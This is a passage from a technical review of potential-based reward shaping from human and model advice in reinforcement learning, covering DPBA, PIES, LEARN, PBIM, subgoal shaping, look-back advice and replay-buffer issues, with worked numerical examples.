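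For example, take an agent at the right-hand edge that keeps pushing right into the wall and receives advice of 1 for each push. With the 2015 settings of γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1 for the potential, the first push lowers the potential from 0 to −0.1. The shaping reward is then 0.99 × (−0.1) − 0 = −0.099, whereas direct praise would give the agent 1. The shaping reward stays negative for the first 95 pushes and takes nearly 800 to reach half of what the teacher gave. An agent whose other action values are still near zero would switch to another action long before that.

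On the four squares, the low discount factor and the faster learning rate make this phase very short. An agent shuttling between the last two squares loses about 0.05 on the first lap and gains about 0.43 on the second.

Another possible explanation is that the shrinking learning rate for Q in the 2015 runs stopped the agent's policy from changing before it could find a loop. But the agent with direct praise apparently used the same schedule and kept getting worse, which counts against this. If slow potentials are the reason, a DPBA agent on the large grid should start to loop after enough episodes. The 2015 runs stopped at 100 episodes, so a longer run would be an easy test.

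### Adding the current potential back

The derivation also suggests a repair. The agent keeps DPBA's shaping reward but chooses the action with the highest

Q_shaped(s,a) + Φₜ(s,a)

From the square next to the goal, stepping back and then finishing is worth 0.3² = 0.09 in environment reward, because it delays the goal by two moves. If the potential of stepping back has settled at −1, its shaped value is 0.09 − (−1) = 1.09, which is higher than the 1 for finishing immediately. Adding the potential back returns the values to 0.09 and 1. With this change, the agent learned the shortest route despite the bad expert.

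Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice, so that the expert gave 1 for every move towards the goal. To their surprise, the corrected agent learned more slowly than Sarsa without advice, although it eventually found the shortest route.

Their explanation is that Q and the potential get out of step. The agent adds the latest potential when it chooses, but Q contains shaping rewards that the program calculated from earlier ones. Positive advice makes the potentials more and more negative, so the agent takes away more than the shaping rewards have put in. In the journal version of the work, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2021), in *Policy invariant explicit shaping*, reported how the potentials of the three good moves changed during learning:

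| Advised move | Episode 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from the first square | −0.09 | −0.37 | −0.56 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.97 |
| Up, from the second | −0.15 | −0.45 | −0.65 | −0.95 | −1.14 | −1.22 |
| Left, into the goal | −0.29 | −0.84 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The first move has a true value of only 0.09. Suppose that at episode 30 the agent's Q for this move still reflects the potential from episode 20, so it is 0.09 + 0.37 = 0.46. Adding the current potential of −0.56 gives −0.10. A push against the wall, which the expert never commented on, has a value of about 0, so it looks better.

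The problem can be stated exactly. Let V be the sum by which the corrected agent chooses, Q_shaped + Φ. Writing out both of DPBA's updates for one step shows that V(s,a) changes by

α[r + γV(s′,a′) − V(s,a)] + [Φ_new(s,a) − Φ_old(s,a)]

as long as the agent doesn't repeat the same action in the same state. The first part is ordinary Sarsa on the environment reward, with no advice in it. The advice comes in only through the second part, the change in the potential, and praise makes that change negative. So the corrected agent is a plain Sarsa agent with a temporary penalty on whatever the teacher praises. The penalty stops when the potential settles. On the four squares this happened at around episode 50, when the corrected agent began to find the best route.

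A fixed action potential doesn't have this defect because it gives the agent an estimate of the action values before learning starts. DPBA's initial estimate is zero everywhere, and the teacher's later advice enters only as changes to the potential, with the wrong sign.

This may also explain the success under bad advice. The expert praised the wrong moves, so a temporary penalty on praised moves would have helped. The learning rates that worked best are consistent with this. With bad advice, the potential's learning rate was four times Q's (0.2 against 0.05). With good advice, Q's rate was twice the potential's (0.2 against 0.1), which keeps the penalty small. On the 20 × 20 grid, where the advice was also good, Q's rate was ten times the potential's, which is the opposite of what the 2015 analysis prescribed and nearly removes the effect of the advice.

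### Taking the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed a different method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns Q from the environment reward alone. Alongside it, the program learns Φ from the negated advice, as in DPBA, but never turns it into a shaping reward. It uses Φ only when the agent chooses an action, by picking the one with the highest

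Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a)

Since −Φ is the praise the agent can expect from then on, this favours actions that lead to more praise. The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each one, where the user picks C. With C = 50, the advice has half its initial weight after 25 episodes and none after 50. The program then stops updating Φ, and the agent becomes an ordinary Sarsa agent.

In PIES, the advice never enters the updates to Q, so Q is guaranteed to converge to the correct values under the usual conditions for Sarsa, which are that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its choices become greedy in the long run. The argument doesn't require any terms to cancel, and it would work for any bounded Φ, however the program obtained it. PIES keeps the symbol Φ and the word "shaping", but it no longer converts advice into a potential-based reward.

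PIES is close to action biasing, the method Knox and Stone found to work best in TAMER+RL. Behboudian and colleagues acknowledge this, along with a related method from 2004, in which Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa used a heuristic to bias a Q-learning agent's choices. The main difference is that action biasing adds the approval the model predicts for the next action, while PIES adds all the approval still to come. Behboudian and colleagues argue that this is more general, just as an agent should take into account more than its next reward.

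The argument is reasonable, but adding up future praise also makes loops attractive. On the 20 × 20 grid, pushing against the wall forever is worth 100 in praise, and the goal is worth at most 1. With C at 100, ξ is still 0.02 in the 99th episode, which would leave the wall worth 2. An agent that had fully learned this potential might avoid the goal until the fading was almost complete. The agents in the experiment evidently did better, but the guarantee covers only what the agent eventually learns, not how it behaves while ξ is above zero. Action biasing avoids this risk by predicting only immediate approval. None of these experiments compares the two methods, so it is unclear whether the benefit of looking ahead outweighs the risk.

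### How well PIES did

On the four squares, the PIES agent found the shortest route under the bad expert. Under the good one, it learned only slightly faster than plain Sarsa, because plain Sarsa needs only a few episodes there. Behboudian and colleagues then tested PIES on the 2015 paper's two tasks, the 20 × 20 grid and cart-pole, with the same good advice as before. PIES learned faster than both plain Sarsa and corrected DPBA on each task. The journal version added mountain car, again with good advice and the same outcome.

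The results are learning curves without summary figures, so the size of the gains is hard to state. The comparison in these larger tasks also omits the original DPBA, which had beaten plain Sarsa on the grid and in cart-pole. When the advice is good, a user may lose nothing by using the flawed method, and could conceivably gain. Bad advice appeared only on the four squares, and all the advice came from formulas, with no live human input.

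The main weakness is the choice of C. For each task, Behboudian and colleagues tried four values and reported the one with the best learning curve:

| Task | Advice | Runs | Values of C tried | Best C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four squares | Bad | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
| Four squares | Good | 50 | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 |
| 20 × 20 grid | Good | 50 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | Good | 30 | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |
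| Mountain car | Good | 20 | 200, 300, 400, 500 | 500 |

Of the settings on the grid, the one that removed the advice soonest worked best for bad advice, and the one that kept it longest worked best for good advice. The paper acknowledges that C should depend on the quality of the advice. But a user who already knew the quality would hardly need a method that is safe against bad advice, since they could ignore the teacher.

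The journal version partly answers this by showing the four-square results for all the values of C. With good advice, the choice of C made almost no difference. With bad advice, even the agent with C = 50 found the best route soon after the bias had gone. So a wrong choice delays learning but doesn't change the final result. The delay is short on four squares, but in mountain car, with C = 500, a wrong teacher would keep influencing the agent for 500 episodes, and nobody has measured how much that would delay learning.

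*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses the same problem. With a fixed schedule, the agent may waste computation and experience on bad advice and give good advice too little weight. The paper proposes a method based on bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among a few options and learn from the results which works best. Behboudian and colleagues had earlier suggested learning ξ from how useful the advice turns out to be, perhaps separately for different parts of the task. Knox and Stone's weight already varied between parts of the task, since it rises only in situations the trainer has recently commented on, but it did not depend on whether the advice was good.

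The schedule also gives a live teacher who steps in late little influence, and none after C episodes. Knox and Stone gave up their own shrinking weights because of the same drawback. The program could restart the schedule each time the teacher gives input, but the guarantee would then hold only if the teacher eventually stopped or the program eventually stopped accepting input.

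## Spoken and written advice

A trainer can use a sentence to name an action the agent hasn't tried yet, such as "go left", or a goal, such as "fetch the key", whereas a key press only lets them judge what the agent has just done. But a sentence takes more processing than a key press. The program has to recognise the words, connect them to the agent's actions and surroundings (a problem known as grounding), and determine how long they apply.

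### A robot trained by voice

Tenorio-Gonzalez, Morales and Villaseñor-Pineda (2010), in *Dynamic Reward Shaping*, had a person talk to a robot while it learned. Some words named actions, and others expressed praise or blame. The program turned the praise and blame into numbers and added them to the environment reward. This extra reward was "dynamic" because it varied over time. The method does not use a potential function. In slides on the same line of work, Morales (2011) describes two uses of speech. The user first steers the robot with spoken commands to produce example runs, and later comments while the robot tries out its current policy.

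The slides list speech-recognition errors as a new problem. The 2010 paper relies on repetition to handle them. It claims that learning still converges as long as most of the spoken rewards in each state are consistent with the goal, and it reports faster learning than ordinary reinforcement learning even with fairly noisy speech. If the program mistakes "good" for "bad" one time in five, a praised action earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 instead of 1, which is still positive. Repetition wouldn't help with a word that the program nearly always mishears, or with a remark that regularly arrives one action too late.

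Consistency with the goal doesn't rule out loops either. In the corridor, the trainer rewarded only steps towards the goal, and shuttling still earned more reward than finishing. The robot was probably protected mainly because, as Morales puts it, feedback changes the reward only temporarily. The program didn't fit a model to predict praise after the person fell silent, so a loop earned extra reward only while somebody kept praising each lap, and a person standing next to a robot would soon notice. Once the remarks stop, the robot learns from environment reward alone, starting from values skewed by the earlier praise. With enough further exploration it can unlearn them, much as an agent using PIES recovers from bad advice.

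### From an instruction to a potential

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) builds a potential from language. The experiments use Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and collects keys. The game gives points so rarely that an agent exploring at random learns almost nothing. Before learning starts, a person writes an instruction, such as to jump over a skull while going left. A network called LEARN (LanguagE-Action Reward Network) then estimates whether the agent's actions fit the instruction.

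The network's only inputs are the instruction and an action-frequency vector, which lists each possible action's share of the agent's actions. If the agent has gone left six times, jumped three times and waited once, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The training data came from recordings of people playing the game. Paid online workers described short clips in their own words, and each description paired with its clip's actions formed a matching example. Goyal and colleagues made non-matching examples by pairing descriptions with actions from elsewhere. The network learned to output the probability p that the actions and the description match.

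The potential is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch:

Φ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

It runs from −1 to 1, and the shaping reward is its discounted change, as usual:

F = γΦ(after the action) − Φ(before it)

Suppose γ is 0.99 and p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the agent jumps. The potential rises from 0 to 0.4, so the agent earns about 0.4. If its next action lowers p to 0.6, the potential falls to 0.2 and the agent loses about 0.2.

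Goyal and colleagues defined 15 tasks, each requiring the agent to get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal. On average, agents completed the tasks 60% more often with the language reward than without it, or 160 completions for every 100.

The counts omit the order of actions and where the agent takes them. "Go left, then jump" and "jump, then go left" produce the same vector, and an agent can match an instruction by pressing the right buttons in the wrong room. *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extended LEARN to match instructions with trajectories from the game. The extended version succeeded more often on average than the original on a set of 15 Montezuma's Revenge tasks, which is some evidence that better grounding matters.

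### Does the guarantee cover past actions?

Potentials over actions caused the trouble with DPBA. LEARN's potential also depends on actions, but only on those the agent has already taken, whereas DPBA's depends on the action the agent is about to choose.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, worked out the general case, in which the potential may depend on anything that has happened so far. Counted from time t to the end of the episode at time N, the shaping rewards add up to

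γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ

When the agent chooses its action at time t, the history up to that point is fixed, and so is Φₜ. Φₜ therefore lowers every action's value by the same amount, as a potential over states does, and the agent doesn't need to add anything back. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same argument for potentials over the states an agent has visited.

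The first term is left over from the end of an episode. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves policy invariance for bounded potentials over histories if the final potential is zero and the shaping uses the same discount factor as the return. LEARN's formula doesn't set the final potential to zero, so this term can remain when an episode of Montezuma's Revenge ends. Accordingly, a comparison table by Forbes and colleagues lists LEARN as preserving the optimal policy, but not in episodic environments.

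The leftover can be large. The example command in *rl-learn*, the code released with LEARN, gives the language reward a weight of 1. If completing a task also earns 1, a failed attempt that fits the instruction well and ends at a potential of 0.9 receives a higher return than an equally long success that ends at −0.5, much as the worthless exit had a higher return than the rewarding one in Grześ's example. Such cases are probably rare when the instruction describes a good route, so the 15 tasks were unlikely to expose the problem.

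*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, however, that when the final potential is set to zero, every attempt that ends without reaching the goal has the same return, no matter how close it came. The paper deliberately keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed. Early attempts at Montezuma's Revenge nearly all fail, so part of LEARN's gain may have come from the term that breaks the guarantee.

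Another difficulty is that the proof compares the values of actions given the whole history, but an agent may know only its current state. Suppose two routes, left and right, lead to the same square, and one more step from there reaches the goal and earns 1. The left route earns an extra 0.5 on the way. The instruction is to go right, so the potential at the square is 0.8 if the agent came by the right route and 0 if it came by the left. The potential is 0 at the start and the end, and there is no discounting. Going left earns 1.5 in total and going right earns 1, with or without shaping.

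A Sarsa agent that keeps a single value for the square gets this wrong. If it usually goes right, it learns that the last step is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. It then values going right at 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and going left at 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, because it subtracts a potential of 0.8 from the left-hand route, which received only 0.5. Occasional exploratory moves to the left hardly change the estimate. An agent that learned from complete returns, or whose state included its past actions, would avoid the error. None of the papers tests for this error in LEARN, and it could affect any potential that depends on more than the agent can observe.

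### Giving back the praise

Forbes and colleagues also offer Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), a method for converting a finished stream of extra rewards. PBIM gives each reward as it comes and subtracts the total at the last step of the episode. They designed it for bonuses that a program computes to encourage exploration, but the proof requires only that a reward not depend on actions the agent takes later. Praise meets this condition if the program turns it into a reward as soon as it receives it.

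Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 0.99, and a person says "good" after each of the first two, worth 1 each time. Discounted to the start, the praise is worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. At the third step the program charges

1/0.99² + 1/0.99 ≈ 2.03

which is also worth 1.99 when discounted to the start, so the total is zero. Circling for praise until time runs out therefore gains the agent nothing overall.

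Unlike LEARN, PBIM needs no fitted model or learned potential, and it could be added to the voice-trained robot as it stands. But it removes the reward for praise only when the episode ends, so the agent keeps that reward if the episode never ends. The amount subtracted for a remark also grows with the time since it was made. At γ = 0.99, the program must subtract more than 20,000 times the original value of a remark made a thousand steps before the end. Forbes and colleagues warn that an agent may temporarily learn that states near the end are bad, and they offer a version that first subtracts the average reward. Crediting a late remark to an earlier action may also break the condition, because the speaker has by then seen what the agent did next.

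The experiments in two small grid environments showed that the conversion stops exploration bonuses from leading an agent to a worse policy and can speed up learning. They didn't involve human advice.

### Text from a language model

There doesn't seem to be a study from 2025 or 2026 in which a program turns people's live spoken or written advice to an agent into a potential. In the closest work, *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a person writes the task, and a language model breaks it into subgoals and scores the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The potential Φ(s,g) of state s under subgoal g is a multiple of that score. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba claim that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policies are best.

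The printed formula doesn't support this when the subgoal changes. It is

F = γΦ(s′,g) − Φ(s,g)

with the same subgoal g in both terms. Suppose the multiple is 1 and the agent has just picked up a key. On arrival the program adds 0.99 × 1, because "get the key" is complete. The next step begins under "open the door", for which the same state scores only 0.2, so the program subtracts 0.2 instead of 1. The agent keeps about 0.8 for completing the subgoal, whether or not the task required it. The cure is the rule of Devlin and Kudenko: the program has to subtract later exactly the number it added on arrival, or else score the new state under the new subgoal from the outset. A person who changed an instruction halfway through a run would create the same problem, and the same rule would solve it.

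Unnecessary subgoals are common. When Hounwanou and colleagues had the language model Qwen-2.5 plan 20 small grid tasks, its plans included 54.8% of the subgoals people had written down and, on average, 5.3 others.

The numerical check of the guarantee uses a task with three states and one potential per state, so it couldn't reveal this fault. It also seems not to set the final potential to zero. With a potential of 1 in every state, the reported value of the best policy falls from 0.9 to 0.71, whereas with a final potential of zero it would fall by 1, to −0.1. All four potentials in the check preserve the best policy, but a final potential of −5, with 0 elsewhere, would not. Finishing would then be worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 5 = −3.15, which is worse than the −1 for staying put for ever. A language model's scores are never negative, but the theorem as stated covers any bounded potential.

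A small trial of the whole system also failed at grounding, because the plans described subgoals in words that the program's completion check didn't recognise. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses a model that takes both images and text as input, notes that an earlier language-model potential needed a hand-made translation of states and actions into words.

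### Following a direction for a while

A spoken direction such as "right" names the action the speaker wants, so a program can carry it out directly. Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, compare such a direction to a push on a person wearing roller skates. The agent starts moving right at once and keeps going until "friction" ends the push, then chooses its own actions again. They suggest starting with pushes that last two to eight seconds, or 4 to 16 steps for an agent that takes two steps a second.

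The advice outlasts the push. The program records the direction for every new state the agent passes through during the push, and the agent follows it whenever it returns to one of those states, until the person gives different advice there. In other states, the agent uses Bayesian Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how uncertain its action values are. Because the advice never enters the reward, it can't lead the agent to repeat actions just to collect praise, but it overrides the learned values until the person changes it.

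The test task was a game in which the agent had to find an injured person and take him to an exit without walking into radiation. When a simulated adviser used only "down" and "right", and each piece of advice pushed the agent for five steps, the agent finished in 10 steps from the first episode on, with a reward of 102. That route passes next to the radiation. When the adviser used four directions, the agent took a 12-step route around the radiation, with a reward of 100.

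If the second set of directions were instead turned into a potential, the agent might go round the radiation at first, but the shorter route is worth 2 more in environment reward, so an agent that kept learning would eventually take it. Policy invariance means that neither the adviser's mistakes nor their preferences change which policy is optimal. Krening and Feigh regard the loss of the adviser's preferences as a fault, because people feel frustrated and powerless when an agent stops doing as they asked. Their argument is convincing when the reward function omits something the person cares about, such as keeping a distance from danger. It is less convincing when the adviser is wrong, because an agent that keeps following the advice repeats the mistake until somebody corrects it.

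When the simulated adviser had a 20% chance of speaking at each step, applying each direction for five steps gave the agent a better start than applying it for one step, but a worse final policy. The agent carried directions over into states next to walls and kept hitting the walls. Krening and Feigh reply that a person would see this and speak up. A person probably would, but the method then depends on somebody watching.

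Twenty-four people then trained this agent and another that used Policy Shaping, which treats "good" and "bad" as evidence about which action is right. People gave about the same number of remarks to each, but the agent that followed directions earned more reward and needed less training time. Participants also found it less frustrating (p = 0.005) and more intelligent. Because one agent received directions and the other only "good" or "bad", the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learning method from that of the kind of advice. The directions were also easy for speech recognition because people used only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right".

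## Subgoals, comparisons and deep networks

A person who says "right" or presses an approval key is judging actions, whereas a potential over states requires knowing which situations are closer to success. Knox and Stone tried to extract this knowledge from approval, but the resulting potential had little effect. People can also supply it directly, by naming places the agent should pass through or by comparing two situations.

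### Naming places on the way

In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Takato Okudo and Seiji Yamada asked people for subgoals, which are intermediate states on a good route to the goal. Their potential depends on the history h, the list of states the agent has visited so far in the episode:

Φ(h) = η × c(h)

Here c(h) is the number of subgoals the agent has reached in the right order, and η is a constant the designer picks. The shaping reward is the usual discounted change, γΦ(h′) − Φ(h). With η at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, the agent earns 0.0099 on reaching the first subgoal, loses 0.0001 on each step between the two, and earns 0.0098 on reaching the second.

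Okudo and Yamada's potential stays high after the agent leaves the subgoal. With a simpler potential, equal to η in the subgoal states and zero everywhere else, the agent would lose its reward as soon as it left the subgoal, even if it was heading for the goal.

Their argument for policy invariance is the same as the one for past actions in the previous section. The same two conditions apply, and the experiments don't fully meet either. In the simplest task, the agent stores one value for each cell and action, regardless of which subgoals it has reached. The printed algorithm also doesn't reset the potential to zero when an episode ends.

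The second omission is probably harmless at the η they used. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1. An agent that reaches it through two subgoals keeps a leftover potential of 0.02, which at γ = 0.99 offsets a detour of slightly less than two steps. On a grid without diagonal moves or random slips, any detour adds at least two steps. At η = 1 the leftover would offset a detour of more than 100 steps, so a badly placed subgoal could change the best route.

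### What the subgoals were worth

Okudo and Yamada had ten people, half of them computer science graduate students, each pick two subgoals for two navigation tasks. One was a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, where a third of the agent's moves failed and sent it in a random direction. In the other, called pinball, the agent had to steer a ball around obstacles by pushing it. Five more people, all amateurs in computer science, typed instructions for a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and carry it to a target. The researchers asked them to teach the robot as they would teach their child. All five gave the same two subgoals: reach a position from which the arm can grasp the object, then grasp it.

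Okudo and Yamada compared these subgoals with random subgoals, with the simpler potential and with no shaping. The table gives the average training time each agent needed to reach a certain standard.

| Task and standard | Human subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | Simpler potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes to get below 50 steps | 35.9 | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball: episodes to get below 1,000 steps | 63.7 | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
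| Robot arm: epochs to reach 60% success | 75.1 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

Human subgoals had the best average in all three tasks. In pinball, their advantage over no shaping was statistically significant. Okudo and Yamada found no significant advantage in the four rooms, but their test was probably too weak because it included the simpler potential, whose enormously varied results would have hidden smaller differences. Calculated from the reported averages and spreads, the gap between 35.9 and 53.9 is about ten standard errors, although the 1,000 runs with human subgoals came from only ten people. With the robot arm, the advantage over no shaping could be due to chance.

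Random subgoals did almost as well as human ones in both navigation tasks. Okudo and Yamada explain that about 65% of the random states in the four-rooms task, and about 20% in pinball, happened to lie on an optimal route. None did in the robot task. That was the only task in which human subgoals were significantly better than random ones, and only at the 60% standard. So people's knowledge seems to matter most when a useful intermediate state is hard to find by chance.

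The simpler potential did badly because it in effect made the subgoal a destination. A fixed potential acts like a set of starting values, so the agent begins with high values around the subgoal and has to unlearn them. This unlearning is slow because the learning rate in the four rooms was only 0.01. After 1,000 episodes, these agents still needed 552 steps on average, compared with 25 for agents without shaping.

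The participants did not have to supply numbers, but Okudo and Yamada still had to choose η. They searched over several values for each navigation task, and the best value in both tasks was one hundredth of the goal reward. Setting η to 1 in the four-rooms task made learning worse. The participants also gave all their subgoals before training began, so they could not add one after seeing the agent get stuck.

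### Advice for an agent without action values

The robot arm can move by any amount in any direction, so it has no short list of actions whose values the agent could compare. Agents for such tasks often use an actor-critic method. One network, the actor, gives the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. Another, the critic, estimates V(s), the return the agent can expect from state s. After each step, the program calculates

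δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The program makes the action more likely if δ is positive, meaning the step went better than the critic predicted, and less likely if δ is negative.

This is a problem for action potentials, because the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action, and an actor has no action values to add it to. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, moved the correction into the actor's update. The critic learns from the shaped reward:

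δ = r + γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The actor learns from δ + Φ(s,a), because δ alone could make it less likely to choose the advised action, as in the earlier example of pushing and pulling.

The correction has a side effect that becomes visible when the two terms in Φ(s,a) cancel. The actor's signal is then

r + γΦ(s′,a′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

The advice about the action the agent has just taken is gone, leaving only the advice about the next action, which the program credits to the action before it. A teacher's hint to push therefore makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did just before it pushed, rather than directly making pushing more likely.

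Xiao and colleagues also tested look-back advice, a second form from the 2003 paper that introduced look-ahead advice. Its shaping reward compares the current action with the previous one, written here as a₋ in state s₋:

F = Φ(s,a) − Φ(s₋,a₋)/γ

The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's current action, so the actor's update is left uncorrected. The advised action gets its reward immediately.

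One experiment ran ten trials in a version of mountain car where the agent chooses how hard to push. Pushing uses energy, so an agent that hasn't yet found the goal may learn to stay at the bottom of the valley. The state potential rose with the car's position, and the action potential was 1 for pushing in the direction of travel and 0 otherwise. At the end of training, the agent reached the goal in 10% of trials without shaping, 20% with the state potential, 40% with look-ahead advice and 100% with look-back advice. In a grid with a puddle to jump over, look-back advice cut the time to learn the route from about 125 episodes to 25. Look-ahead advice helped in the first few episodes, but learning the route took about as long as it did without advice.

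Xiao and colleagues suggest that look-ahead advice suffers from poor estimates of the next action. The missing Φ(s,a) seems a simpler explanation.

Look-back advice may succeed partly because its guarantee is weaker. The paper proves convergence for look-ahead advice and states that the proof for look-back advice is similar. But suppose a machine has two buttons and always returns to the same state. Button A gives no reward and button B gives 0.5, but the advice assigns A a potential of 1 and B a potential of 0. Pressing A adds a shaping reward of 1, which the program subtracts at the next press, whichever button that is. The critic has only one value for the state, so it can't attribute the subtraction to A. The actor's signal is therefore 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and it learns to choose A, the wrong button.

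The error disappears if the next state is enough to identify the agent's last action. In mountain car, a single push barely changes the car's position and speed, so look-back advice may have worked much like advice added directly to the reward. This did no harm in these trials because the advice was good.

Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended both forms to several agents learning together. Each agent has its own potential, which can depend on what all the agents do, and its actor gets the same correction. They report that agents learned faster and earned higher rewards with advice than without it in three tasks with sparse rewards. They say that non-experts could easily provide the advice, but it has to be complete before training starts.

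### Human feedback in Atari games

Baicen Xiao, the first author of both papers, also worked on a system that does use feedback during training. In *FRESH* (Feedback-based REward SHaping; Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020), a human operator judged states and actions in recordings of the agent's play. The recordings came from the replay buffer, a store of past transitions that many deep-learning agents learn from repeatedly. A neural network learned to predict the operator's feedback for states and actions the operator hadn't seen, much as TAMER's Ĥ does.

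FRESH converts the network's output to a shaping reward and adds it to the environment reward. The method's summary mentions no potential, and the 2022 paper treats converting human feedback into a shaping reward as an alternative to potential-based shaping. So FRESH probably adds the feedback directly rather than through a potential, in which case it has no guarantee of policy invariance.

FRESH nevertheless scored much higher than the leading deep-learning methods of the time in the Atari games Bowling and Skiing, where rewards are late or rare. It beat a human expert's score by 21.4% in Bowling and matched one in Skiing. These results were measured by the games' own scores, so any false incentives from the feedback can't have done much damage in these two games. They might still do so in a game where the agent can collect approval by repeating a loop of actions.

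### Learning a potential from comparisons

Comparisons between situations suit a potential better than approval does, because they rank states. For example, a person might look at two pictures of a robot and decide which shows it closer to opening the door. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko build a potential from such judgements, but they get them from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, instead of a person.

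The agent first explores without guidance for 10,000 steps. Every 4,000 steps after that, the program draws 20 random pairs from the images the agent has produced. It sends each pair to the model with a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer". The model describes what the images have in common and how they differ, then picks the one closer to the goal or indicates that there is no difference.

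A second network learns to give each image a score x that fits these answers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the probability that the first image is better is

e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂)

If the scores are 2 and 0, this is about 0.88. The program then squeezes the score into a fixed range to get the potential:

Φ(s) = 0.9 / (1 + e^−x)

The two images get potentials of about 0.79 and 0.45, so at γ = 0.99 an agent that moves from the second to the first receives a shaping reward of about 0.33. A final state has a potential of zero, so shaping subtracts the previous state's potential from the reward for entering it. Müller and Kudenko keep the potential below the goal reward of 1 so that a step into a final goal state still earns a total of at least 0.1.

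The experiments covered seven simulated robot tasks, with five runs for each. Four involved objects on a table (a door, a window, a drawer and a button), and three took place in a cluttered kitchen. In all seven tasks, the method learned faster than an agent given only the environment reward, though only slightly for the door and the drawer. On the button task, it even beat a hand-designed reward that had access to exact positions.

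Müller and Kudenko also tried adding a score learned from such comparisons directly to the environment reward. This worked about as well on the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning on the button, the stove burner and the light switch.

### When the judge is wrong

The models they used were small and often wrong. When Müller and Kudenko checked 10,000 comparisons for each task, accuracy ranged from 48% for the drawer to 75% for the microwave. Always choosing the same position would have scored 49.5%. In all four table tasks, the models favoured the second image in at least 80% of their answers. Because the program pairs images at random, answers that depend only on position are no better than random guesses. They tend to pull the scores together and flatten the potential.

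To test the effect of errors, they replaced the model with a formula that gave correct judgements, then reversed a chosen share of them. They ran the door task 20 times at each level of accuracy. Learning clearly sped up once 60% of the labels were correct. When most labels were wrong, agents at first did worse than unshaped ones because the potential drew them away from the goal. But they still learned the task, even when every label was wrong.

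This is what the theory predicts, but the tasks were also forgiving of errors in the potential. The environment gives a reward of 1 for every step the object spends in its goal position, so an agent that gets it there early and keeps it there can collect nearly 100 in discounted reward, while the potential is at most 0.9. When the score is added directly to the reward, its errors can accumulate at every step, which probably explains why that method did worse on several tasks.

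Müller and Kudenko report that agents at every level of accuracy eventually did better than the unshaped ones. They suggest that even a misleading potential makes exploration more efficient. Another possible cause is that the unshaped agents' replay buffers held 1,000,000 transitions, while the shaped agents' held 200,000. Random subgoals also helped in Okudo and Yamada's navigation tasks, so a study of human advice needs a control group that gets meaningless advice. Without one, researchers may credit people's knowledge with gains that almost any extra signal would have produced.

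No person made these comparisons. A run of 1,000,000 steps needs about 5,000 of them, which would take someone nearly seven hours at five seconds each. Ten pairs per batch worked about as well as 20 and would halve that time, but five did noticeably worse.

The evidence on these methods includes little input from real people. Okudo and Yamada's participants supplied information about states, but only before training. In the 2019 experiments, the researchers wrote the action potentials themselves as formulas. FRESH is the only system here in which a person judged the agent's own behaviour during training, and it probably doesn't use a potential. These studies therefore don't show how well a potential would work if a person trained it with live comparisons.

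### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Müller and Kudenko's potential changes after every batch of comparisons, while the replay buffer still holds transitions from before the change. Suppose a transition led from a state with potential 0.2 to one with potential 0.5, and the program stored a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.2 ≈ 0.30. After an update, the network outputs potentials of 0.6 and 0.4 for the same two states. The transition would now earn 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.6 ≈ −0.20, but the buffer still contains the old reward.

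Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for dynamic potentials allows such changes as long as the agent experiences its rewards in order, but a replay buffer mixes transitions from different times. In the corridor from A through B to the goal, suppose the agent stepped from A to B when B had a potential of 1, and received a shaping reward of 0.99. The potential of B later fell to zero, and the agent then stepped back to A for a shaping reward of zero. When the agent relearns from both transitions, the old reward recreates a positive cycle worth 0.99 per lap, even though the potential was valid at every moment.

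Bahrpeyma compares several ways of handling this:

- The program can keep the rewards as they were. They are then a faithful record of what the agent received, but the critic has to learn from a mixture of potentials.
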